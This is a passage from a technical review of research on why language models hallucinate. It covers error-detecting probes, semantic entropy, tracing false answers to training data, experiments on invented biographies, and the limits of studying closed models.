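| | Mistral-7B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Llama 3 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the answer | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
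| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The signal was already fairly strong before the model had written anything. It weakened as the response went on, then peaked at the answer. On trivia questions, the probe beat the model's own output scores by 0.10 for Mistral but only 0.04 for Llama. Much of what the probe detected was therefore already visible in the output probabilities.

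The probes transferred poorly between datasets. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, most AUROCs were above 0.5, but few were better than those of the token scores, which need no training. The exceptions mostly involved pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Even these results overstate the transfer a little, because an AUROC of 0.3 was counted as 0.7, the value that reversing the probe's scores would give. A developer using the probe on new questions wouldn't know to reverse its scores.

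The researchers then sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. A probe identified the questions on which a model gave more than ten different answers fairly well (AUROCs of 0.84–0.90). It was much worse at identifying those on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59–0.67). This suggests the activations reflect a model's uncertainty more clearly than its confident mistakes.

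Using the probe to choose among the 30 answers raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions. The researchers had selected those groups because the model showed no preference for the right answer, which left a lot of room for improvement. On questions the model mostly got right, the probe added very little. Later work on hidden knowledge also found only a small overall gain from choosing answers this way.

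### Semantic entropy

If the signal is mostly uncertainty, researchers may be able to measure it without using activations. The probability of a single token is a poor measure in longer answers. In 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5-9B, Yeom and colleagues found that the probability of the generated token gave an AUROC of only 0.55–0.62 around the point where the answer appeared. A model may also split its probability among different ways of writing the same date, such as "March 14", "14 March" and "the fourteenth of March".

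Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured uncertainty over meanings instead:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

In the simplest version, *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*, and:

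semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

Suppose a model that never learned Elin Marwick's birthday answers the question ten times. Three answers mean August 12, two mean May 3, and the other five each give a different date. The semantic entropy is −(0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.36 + 0.32 + 1.15 = 1.83. The table compares this with two other invented cases.

| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
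|---|---|
| March 14 nine times, March 4 once | 0.33 |
| August 12 three times, May 3 twice, five other dates once each | 1.83 |
| August 12 ten times | 0 |

If all ten answers were worded differently, entropy based on wording would be ln 10, or 2.30, in every row. The last row shows the method's main weakness. A model that repeats the same false date every time has the lowest possible semantic entropy, so the method rates its answer as safer than the mostly correct answers in the first row.

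Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to "confabulations", which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. Their method can also group answers incorrectly. In one of their examples, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so indicated uncertainty about a correct answer.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording and 0.698 for a version of P(True). A probe reached 0.687, and did worse on questions unlike its training data. This comparison probably understates what probes can do, because Farquhar and colleagues trained theirs on only 400 questions per dataset and used the final hidden state rather than the tokens of the answer.

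The version that only counts answers needs no activations or token probabilities, so it also works on closed models. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people, then used this method to look for false claims. It detected them better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true did. However, it requires generating several extra answers for each claim and comparing their meanings.

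### Confident errors despite knowledge

A model may repeat an error because it learned a falsehood, in which case no internal sign of doubt need exist. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for a more surprising case, in which a model is confident in a wrong answer although it can give the right one. They tested open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and an answer had to pass three checks:

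- The model answers the plain question correctly in one greedy attempt and five sampled ones.
- It answers wrongly when extra text comes before the question.
- Its certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold, chosen to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as possible.

Researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. Between 10% and 40% of the errors that counted as certain by the first two measures also counted as certain by the third. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. About 20% of these errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral-7B, and of at least 0.9 in the tuned version.

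Some errors would pass any imperfect threshold by chance, so Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same ones recurred with two different introductions. They measured confidence by first-token probability, and overlap as the number of errors in both sets divided by the number in either. For the tuned Mistral model on trivia, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size. The confident errors therefore follow some pattern.

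The introductions may explain part of the result. One describes two students, Alice and Bob. Alice is smarter, but Bob answers the questions, and he only needs to pass and is better off guessing than leaving a blank. A wrong answer may therefore be a reasonable imitation of Bob. The other introduction is a child's polite request for help with a school project. It gives no such reason to answer wrongly, but it also led to confident errors.

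The 10–40% range also covers only errors on questions the model had just answered correctly, so it isn't the share of all false answers that are confident. The experiment shows that a detector based on uncertainty will miss these errors. Because all three measures of certainty come from the output, the experiment doesn't test whether a probe could find the errors in the activations.

### False answers that look like recall

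*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's activations can be used to distinguish true statements from errors that follow a strong association. For example, a model can use the close association between Barack Obama and Chicago to say correctly that he worked there, or falsely that he was born there. If activations only show that the model is recalling something about Obama, it will be hard to tell the two statements apart with a probe.

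Researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 factual prompts and sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject's name. To measure this, they blocked attention from the rest of the prompt to the name and recorded how far the output probabilities shifted. They called an error associated if the shift was larger than the average for right answers, and unassociated otherwise. They then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from right answers.

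| AUROC | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

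The bottom row is evidence against the view that probes detect errors as such. The number of people who visit a subject's Wikipedia page, which doesn't depend on the model's activations, detects unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do. On associated errors, where popularity is useless, the best probe's score falls to 0.69.

Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated, so a detector could miss many associated errors and still do well overall. But they were more common for well-known subjects. Among roughly the most popular third, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated ones, so associated errors made up about 29% of all errors. People's questions probably involve well-known subjects more often than a random list of facts does.

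Training the model to abstain had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 questions it got right. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on questions that had led to associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

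The researchers counted an error as associated only if it depended on the subject at least as much as a typical right answer does, so some of the similarity between these errors and right answers is unsurprising. They acknowledge this for the attention results. They also probed the last layer at the token from which the model predicts its answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues got their best results at the answer itself, usually in middle or later layers. A better-placed probe might therefore do better than 0.69. That score is already well above chance, so the activations do seem to contain some information about these errors beyond familiarity. The experiment supports the claim that familiarity accounts for most of the signal, but not the stronger claim that the activations contain no sign of error.

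### Detectors on new data

Many detectors published in 2026 score very high on data similar to their training data. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 0.94–0.96 for simple probes on three benchmarks, and *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports more than 0.98 on one of them, HaluEval.

Results for other methods on such data are a reason for caution. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable*, no method based on sampling scored above 0.55, although one such method, semantic entropy, had averaged 0.79 in tests by Farquhar and colleagues. One possible reason is that some benchmarks supply both a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Sampling measures how varied the model's own answers are, so it gives both supplied answers the same score. A probe processes the supplied text, so it can also exploit differences in style between the two answers.

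As a control for this, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes comparing the probe with a second classifier trained only on the words and short phrases in each statement. The paper applies this control to published probes for Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. The probes were trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, then tested on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. Both probes were right 97% of the time, compared with 49% for the wording-only classifier. Neither style nor a regularity specific to numbers can explain this result.

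The results were very different for another pair of datasets, in which the training statements said that one number was larger than another and the test statements said that one was smaller. The wording classifier was wrong every time, and the 13-billion-parameter model's probe was right only 7% of the time. Both had probably learned a cue such as a large number coming first, which indicates truth in one dataset and falsehood in the other. The larger model's probe was right 55% of the time, close to chance.

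*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports the highest AUROCs for transfer to a new benchmark. Its probes judge whether a text in the prompt supports an answer. After training on one dataset, they reached 0.837–0.943 on questions from HaluEval. These are input hallucinations, so the result is weak evidence about errors from memory. But it does show that a detector can succeed without access to the internal state of the model that wrote the answer, because the activations came from a second model that had only read it. A high AUROC alone therefore can't show that a model has an internal sign of its own errors. *Grounding Probes* also warns that a cutoff chosen on the training data can be badly wrong on new data, even where the AUROC is high.

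*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that activations contain some directions that track truth across many subjects and others that do so within only one, which could explain why probes transfer well in some tests and badly in others. Linear probes transferred well between most of the kinds of truth the paper tested, including definitions, empirical facts and logic, but failed on two kinds of lying, one of them sycophantic. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. The similarity between two probes' directions predicted almost perfectly how well one would work on the other's data (R² = 0.98).

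This makes Orgad and colleagues' poor transfer results less discouraging, since a probe trained on one dataset may have learned a direction that works only for that dataset. But joint training includes examples of every kind of error in the test, and a developer can't collect examples of a kind of error that nobody has noticed yet.

### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe is separate from the model, so even a perfect one would show only that the activations contain information about errors. The model's later layers may not use that information. Self-assessment is somewhat better evidence that the model uses it, because a model that rejects its own wrong answer must have based the rejection on some information. But the model rejects the answer after the answer is in the prompt, and it may not use the same information when deciding whether to answer.

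Changing the activations is a more direct approach, as in the steering experiments with known-entity features. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, directions specific to one subject change a model's output more effectively than general ones. The direction that best detects errors on new data may therefore not be the one that most affects the model's output.

A test of use could start with an instruction-tuned model that sometimes abstains. For each question, researchers would measure the probability that the model abstains, then make it answer anyway and grade the answer. The AUROC of the abstention probability shows how well abstention tracks errors. Suppose it is 0.75. The researchers would then replace the activations' component along the probe's direction with its average value, so that it no longer varies between questions, and measure again:

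- If the AUROC falls to about 0.5 while the accuracy of the forced answers stays the same, the model was using that direction to decide when to abstain.
- If it stays at 0.75, the model was deciding on some other basis, or had a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

Neutralising random directions would show whether any disturbance of this size has the same effect. To rule out familiarity, all the questions should be about well-known people, and those in the questions the model gets right should be as well known as those in the questions it gets wrong. If the model still abstained more often on questions it would get wrong, and this pattern disappeared only when researchers neutralised the probe's direction, the model would be using a sign of error rather than a sign of an unfamiliar name.

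## Which training text and which stage of training produce the errors?

Researchers study how training led to a model's errors by searching the training text, comparing versions of the model from different points in training, or training a new model on text they wrote themselves. They need these methods because a finished model's activations can't show whether its training text ever contained the right answer, or when the model learned a wrong one.

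### How often a fact appears in real text

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how often facts occur in the training text of several open models. A fact can be worded in many ways, so searching for one sentence would miss most mentions of it. They used software that recognises people, places and things to count the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. For the question of which city the poet Dante was born in, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

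They then tested the models on trivia questions. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant, and more than 55% when about 10,000 were. The prompts included four example questions, all of them answered, so most of the failures were probably wrong answers rather than abstentions. When a question's subject and answer rarely appeared together, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them did not predict accuracy.

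Two comparisons suggest that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. Human annotators, who had the relevant text in front of them, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Models from the GPT-Neo family showed the same pattern when the prompt included the Wikipedia passage with the answer.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect of removing documents and retraining. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then chose 100 trivia questions from each tenfold range in the number of relevant documents, deleted all of those documents and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the two differed little on questions that had few, because the first model had already done badly on them.

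This is good evidence that the documents cause the right answers, but the deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues try to allow for this by comparing only the questions whose documents they removed, but the shorter training could have lowered accuracy on those too. Training a third model after deleting 30% of the documents at random would have measured that effect.

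The document counts are rough. In a sample of 300 questions, only a third of the "relevant" documents contained enough information to answer, so ten such documents may include about three usable statements of the fact. The researchers also dropped questions with no relevant documents, because they suspected software errors. The study therefore can't isolate facts that appeared once or never in the training text. It does show that real networks often fail on facts that appeared there several times. The statistical account allows for these failures but doesn't predict them.

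Accuracy on rare facts rose slowly with model size. Extrapolating from this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest model they measured, to match human accuracy on facts with fewer than 100 relevant documents (the figure in the paper's introduction is 10¹⁵). The estimate assumes that nothing else about training changes, but researchers later found in experiments that the wording of the training text can matter a great deal.

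### Matching an answer to its source

Document counts don't show which text led to a particular answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a search tool for the fully open OLMo models that looks for the model's own words in its training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the data come to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training examples. The tool works in five steps:

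1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data. A sorted index of the data makes this fast.
2. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, and favours long stretches with uncommon words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches into a single highlight.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and answer.

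When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle dates from the 1962 World's Fair, for example, the tool highlighted the statement and linked to pages that contain the same words. The tool takes 4.5 seconds to process a typical answer of about 450 tokens.

A highlight is not evidence that a statement is true. Suppose an OLMo model writes "Elin Marwick was born on August 12". The words "Elin Marwick was born on" match the parish page, which gives the date as March 14, and the words "was born on August 12" match pages about other people. If both stretches pass the filter, the tool merges them into one highlight covering the whole false sentence, even though no document contains that sentence.

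Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as support for it. A document is a cause only if the model would have answered differently without it. *TRAK* (2023) calls the search for such documents "fact tracing". In its test, researchers fine-tune a model on a set of abstracts and pick out the facts that the model gets right only afterwards, so they know that the causes must be somewhere in that set. Liu and colleagues consider existing methods for estimating each document's influence too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. Word-for-word matching is a substitute that requires less computation.

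OLMoTrace can also miss the true source because it looks for exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code after renaming the variables and functions, and each new name broke up the match. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks. Similarly, an exact search for "March 14" would miss a page with "14 March".

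Matches to training text may also fall outside the part of a response that researchers want to explain. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared OLMo-2-32B's moral judgements with training text. Of the tokens that matched, 86% were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. The decision is probably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain part of the difference.

### Whether the right fact was in the text

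*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) sorts false answers by whether the training text contained the right fact, a wrong fact (or a right one out of context), or neither. These categories can overlap, because a large collection of web pages may contain both news articles that place Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that place it in Kenya.

Their benchmark has 10,923 prompts, and they traced errors from several of its tasks. The pattern differed sharply between tasks.

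In one task, models wrote Python programs, and the researchers looked for imported packages that don't exist in the official Python index. OLMo-7B invented 73 package names, and 28 of them (38%) occurred in its training data. Only OLMo's data were public, so for the Llama and GPT models the researchers searched public collections that resemble the likely training text. There they found 21 of the 29 names that Llama-3-70B invented (72%).

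When the researchers examined some of the matching documents, they found that the names were often correct in their original context. A name might belong to a module inside one project, a discontinued package or a program in another language, and the model had used it in the wrong place. Some of the names, such as "my_class", are so generic that they would appear in any large collection of code. To show that the invented names came from this text, the researchers would need to know how often equally plausible names that no model invented appear in it.

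Another task reused the snowballing experiment's questions about US senators and their colleges. The right college was often in the training text. This fits the view that a model can have a fact and still give a wrong answer, but a fact's presence in the training text doesn't prove that the model stored it. BLOOM missed about three quarters of the questions that had around ten relevant training documents.

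For the third task, the researchers asked about meetings that could not have happened, such as one between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died before Nietzsche was born. The paired names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models probably did not copy the meetings from a false account. Few people write about meetings that never took place, so the right answer is also unlikely to appear in any text, and a model has to work it out from the dates.

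Ravichander and colleagues conclude that hallucinations have no single cause. The differences between tasks support this, even though the categories describe the training text rather than what the model learned from it.

### Imitation of false text

Kalai and colleagues' theorems assume training text without errors. Real text contains many, and pretraining makes a model more likely to state a popular myth, just as it does with a fact. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, an early test of how models mimic human falsehoods. A model that repeats a common misconception may well have learned it from people who believed it, but its answers alone can't show that.

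In HALoGEN, Ravichander and colleagues combined 817 TruthfulQA questions with wrong answers and asked models for scientific references that support them. Other false claims brought the total to 1,780 prompts. OLMo-7B supplied references for 95% of the prompts, and 75% of the titles were missing from the index the researchers used. GPT-4 supplied references for 48%, and 33% of its titles were missing from it. Since the falsehood is in the prompt, these results measure compliance with a user more than imitation of training text.

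Clear cases of imitation are hard to find in these studies. The package names come closest, but the sources the researchers list are mostly correct text that the model used out of context. The link Sun and colleagues found between OLMo's false answers and its training text doesn't clearly show imitation either, because two names that often appear together can lead the model to a false answer that no document states.

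### Learning and forgetting during training

Searching the training text doesn't account for the order in which the model trains on it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) slightly altered a large model's training text and followed individual facts through pretraining. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as a small rise in a fact's probability each time the fact appears, followed by a gradual fall while the model trains on other text.

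If so, a model may not learn two facts equally well even if they appear equally often. A model trained on the parish page in the last days of training has had less time to forget Elin Marwick's birthday than one trained on it in the first days. When a fact appears several times, the gains build up only if each new appearance comes before the model has lost the effect of the previous one. The singleton rate doesn't capture these effects because it depends only on how often facts appear, not on when.

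Developers also change how often a fact appears in the training text by removing duplicate documents before training starts. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is now standard practice because it reduces word-for-word memorisation and improves performance on new text. A fact that hundreds of websites copied from one press release may therefore reach the model only a few times. Experiments with facts about invented people suggest that removing the copies does less harm than one might expect, because exact copies teach a model little that it can use to answer questions.

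### Anya Forger's employer

When a model trained on web text gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace correctly, it may have learned the answer from a biography or from a quiz that asked the same question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people.

One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. A program drew her details at random, so her degree gives no clue to her employer. The only exception is her city of work, which follows from her employer.

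The main model used the GPT-2 design and had 124 million parameters. The researchers pretrained it on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. If Anya is in the test half, the model has trained on her biography many times and has learned how to answer from questions about other people, but it has never trained on a question about her.

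In the simplest version, Anya had a single six-sentence biography, and the model trained on it 540 times. The model learned to continue the biographies almost perfectly, getting the first token of each fact right more than 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes through the text.

The researchers then changed how the biographies presented the same facts.

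| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

Probes suggest why. With one biography in a fixed order, a probe placed just before Anya's birthday could hardly predict her employer. A probe succeeded only at the word before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned that "Meta" follows a particular sequence of birthday, city, university and degree, not that Anya works there. A question about her employer gives her name but not that sequence. With five varied biographies, a probe could predict all six facts almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text.

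This explains why Calderon and colleagues found that models can complete a Wikipedia passage but fail on a question about the same fact. It also limits what fine-tuning can reveal about which facts a model has stored. If a model fine-tuned on questions about other people can't name Anya's employer, the employer may still be in its parameters, tied to the wrong cue.

The training stage at which the questions appear also matters. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the pretraining data, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though it had seen only one biography of each person. However, questions made up about 80% of the entries in that data, far more than in ordinary web text.

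Varied biographies of some people can also help a model answer questions about people who have only one. When the researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, accuracy on the original people, who still had one each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text instead did not have this effect. Real training text describes many people repeatedly, so a model may be able to learn Elin Marwick's birthday from one page in a form that it can retrieve. The benefit probably depends on how closely that page resembles the pages about those people.

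### When recall appears, and false confidence with it

Zucchet and colleagues used similar biographies to find out when a model starts to recall facts. Their standard model has 44 million parameters and trains on 64,000 people. Each person appears in about 32 biographies on average, with the sentences in a new order each time. The researchers held back some wordings for testing, so a model could not score well by repeating a sentence from memory.

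One person, James Frida Zhu, was born in Shanghai. Birthplaces come from a list of 800 cities, each equally likely. The measure is the loss on the right answer, −ln *p*(Shanghai).

Early in training, the model learns which cities can fill the gap but nothing about James. It gives each city a probability of about 1/800, which corresponds to a loss of 6.68. The loss then stays at that level for a while before the probability of Shanghai starts to rise. This plateau lengthens almost in proportion to the number of people.

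During the plateau, the model learns to direct more of its attention to the person's name when it predicts a fact. To test whether this matters, Zucchet and colleagues trained new models with attention patterns copied from saved versions of an earlier model. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. They infer that the model retains little from the text it is trained on before the plateau ends.

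They also tested each version on 16,000 people who were not in the training text. For these strangers, the best possible prediction is a probability of 1/800 for every city. The model makes roughly this prediction during the plateau, but as soon as it begins to recall facts about people in the training text, it becomes overconfident about strangers. Suppose it gives one city a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest evenly among the other 799. If the stranger's birthplace is random, the average loss is 7.37, compared with 6.68 for giving every city 1/800.

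The statistical account doesn't explain these errors, because almost everyone in the training text appears more than once. Its lower bound also applies only to text like the training text, and the test asks about people from outside it. Nothing in training penalised the model for confident statements about unfamiliar people. Zucchet and colleagues report that gradually adding people during training made little difference, although regularly encountering new names, as happens in natural text, might be expected to discourage such confidence.

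The model was less confident about unfamiliar people than about people it had learned about, so its false answers were partly detectable. This fits the evidence that familiarity accounts for much of what probes detect.

Fine-tuning on new people then damaged what the model had learned about the old ones. Much of the loss came within the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people. Mixing old biographies into the new training reduced the damage but did not prevent the initial drop. Attention patterns barely changed, and a small network with no attention showed the same behaviour, so the researchers infer that the damage was in the MLP layers. Further training on people the model had already seen, but rarely, caused no collapse and raised accuracy on those people from about 50% to nearly 70%.

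### How much carries over to natural text

Researchers can tell what caused a change when they use invented biographies, because they control everything else. They use natural text to test whether the same thing happens in models that people use, but the evidence from those tests is uneven.

| Result with invented biographies | Closest evidence from natural text |
|---|---|
| Varied wording makes facts retrievable | Allen-Zhu and Li report that another group confirmed their results with Llama-7B, a model pretrained on ordinary text |
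| New facts damage old ones | Kaplan and colleagues found a similar loss in small open-weight models, and traced it to interference between similar names |
| Facts fade while a model trains on other text | Chang and colleagues found gradual forgetting in a large model, milder than in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments |
| Recall appears after a plateau | Zucchet and colleagues expect similar plateaus in natural text but offer this as speculation |
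| False confidence about strangers appears together with recall | No direct equivalent, because it requires a complete list of the people in the training text |

Allen-Zhu and Li also had a Llama model rewrite their biographies in a more natural style. The celebrity effect remained, and accuracy on people with one biography rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. They report similar results in a follow-up with 20 million invented people and models of up to a billion parameters. These experiments are larger or more lifelike, but their facts are still independent of one another, unlike many real facts. Uzunoglu and colleagues avoided this limitation by changing the singleton rate in real scientific data, but only in fine-tuning.

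The most important difference between the invented biographies and web pages may be that the biographies are all true and consistent with each other. Web pages contradict each other, so a model trains on both right and wrong dates for the same event. Researchers could study imitation with the same control by giving Anya Forger two employers and varying how many biographies name each one and how reliable their sources appear.

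## Do findings from small open models hold for large closed ones?

Most experiments that trace a false answer to its cause use models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer, because researchers can download and alter them. The best-known chatbots run on larger, closed models. Small open models are an inexpensive way to study hallucination if the large closed ones err for the same reasons. If they don't, a remedy that works on the small models may do little for the products people use.

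### What each kind of access allows

The questions in the table suppose that a model gives August 12 as Elin Marwick's birthday, when the right date is March 14.

| What researchers do | Access they need | Question they can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sample many answers, with and without a stated penalty for errors | Closed model | Does the model repeat August 12, vary its answer or abstain, and does the penalty change this? |
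| Read token probabilities | Open weights (some closed services give a few) | How close did March 14 come to winning? |
| Read and change activations | Open weights | Which parts of the computation produce August 12? |
| Compare base and instruction-tuned versions | Open weights for both versions | Did post-training make the model more likely to give a date? |
| Search the training text | Fully open model | How often did the text give March 14, and did it ever give August 12? |
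| Compare checkpoints (saved versions from during training) | Fully open model | Did the model learn March 14 and later lose it? |
| Retrain on altered text | Fully open model and enough computing power | Would more mentions of March 14 have prevented the error? |

Sampling from a closed model is less reliable than it seems. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can change a closed model without notice and later withdraw it. The performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of whether numbers are prime changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. The snowballing experiment used similar questions in the same year, so its error rates may depend partly on the month of the test.

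A closed chatbot may also combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters, search and a chain of thought that users can't read. Outsiders can't tell which part caused a false answer.

Closed services also restrict access to probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues know of none that still lets users look up the probability of any token they choose, as the original GPT-3 service did. Researchers can estimate probabilities by sampling, but this works badly for unlikely answers. Calderon and colleagues drew eight samples per question. If a model gives the answer March 14 a probability of 0.001, eight samples have less than a 1% chance of including it, and researchers would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

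Even when a frontier model is closed, one well-documented false answer from it is enough to show that models of that strength can make the mistake, even if nobody can explain why.

### A study design for one false answer

The following is a proposed study. The false answer, the people and the page counts in it are invented. It uses OLMo 3 7B, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post about the release, lists the training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs among the published material.

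1. **Establish the error.** Researchers ask for Elin Marwick's birthday 100 times in several wordings, and allow the model to abstain. They continue only if August 12 keeps coming back, because a date that appears once may be a random draw.
2. **Count the fact.** They search the training text, including the post-training examples, for every page that mentions her, and check dates in all common formats. Suppose one page gives March 14 and none gives August 12, but 900 pages give August 12 as the birthday of a famous novelist, Joan Marwick.
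3. **Follow it through checkpoints.** At each checkpoint, they compare the probabilities of the two dates, both in an ordinary question and after the opening of the parish page.
4. **Compare the base and tuned versions.** They repeat the measurements on the base model and after each stage of post-training, and record how often each version abstains.
5. **Patch activations.** If the opening of the parish page leads the model to March 14, they copy activations from that run into the run with the ordinary question, one layer at a time. As a control, they copy activations from a run that begins with another potter's page. They also switch off any feature for familiar names and check whether the model then abstains.
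6. **Retrain.** Starting from a checkpoint saved before the model reached the parish page, they train several copies. Some copies get the page once, and others get it ten or a hundred times, in identical or varied wording. Another gets it once but none of the pages about Joan Marwick.

Public checkpoints may be too far apart for the third step. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training. The effect of one page could appear and fade between two of them, so researchers would have to rerun that part of training and save checkpoints more often. For the fourth step, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public versions of OLMo 3 7B from before post-training, after supervised fine-tuning, after training on preferences, and at the end of post-training.

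The results would point to different explanations:

| Explanation | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| The fact was too rare to learn | March 14 gains no probability even after the page's opening, and more copies of the page correct the answer |
| A stronger association won | The page's opening brings out March 14, and removing Joan Marwick's pages corrects the answer to the ordinary question |
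| The internal check misfired | The model shows no trace of March 14, and abstains when researchers switch off the feature for familiar names |
| Post-training encouraged guessing | An earlier tuned version abstains, and a later one gives August 12 |

More than one row could apply. For example, the wrong date might come from Joan Marwick's pages, while the familiar surname keeps the model from abstaining. The study would also explain only one error, so researchers would have to repeat it on a few hundred randomly chosen false answers to learn how common each cause is.

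On a closed model, outsiders could carry out only the first step in full. They could also test whether the model gives March 14 when prompted with the opening of the parish page, since this requires only text. Calderon and colleagues tested closed models in this way. Outsiders could search public web text that resembles the likely training data, but finding nothing there wouldn't show that the model had never trained on the page. They couldn't follow checkpoints, patch activations or repeat the pretraining, and they could compare the base version only if the developer offered it.

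The developer of a closed model could carry out every step. Anthropic drew its attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so these methods work on closed models. Outsiders lack the access to use them or to check the developer's results.

### Evidence that mechanisms carry over

Developers build and train small and large language models in similar ways. The statistical lower bound on errors applies to a model of any size because its proof uses only the model's probabilities.

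Researchers have also found similar internal patterns in different model families. Features for known and unknown names appear in Gemma and Llama models, and Anthropic describes features for known entities in Claude. Neurons that help predict false answers appear in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

But similar features don't always have the same effect. Features for known entities suppress refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but strengthening such a feature had little or no effect on refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. So the evidence for transfer is weakest for the effect that matters most here, where a familiar name causes the model to answer when it should abstain.

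Attribution graphs offer a more direct comparison. Researchers outside Anthropic can use open tools to draw them for small models such as Gemma 2 2B. They could ask Gemma about an obscure detail of a familiar person's life and see whether features for the name suppress features for refusal, as happens in Claude. But Gemma's training text isn't public, so they couldn't also count how often the detail appeared in it. To do both, they would need a fully open model and sparse components trained to imitate its MLPs.

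Some findings from small models have led to correct predictions about closed ones. For example, the laws of knowledge overshadowing came from small and medium-sized open models, and GPT-4o made the kind of error they predict. Such a test needs only the large model's output. It supports the proposed mechanism but does not prove it, since a different mechanism could produce the same error.

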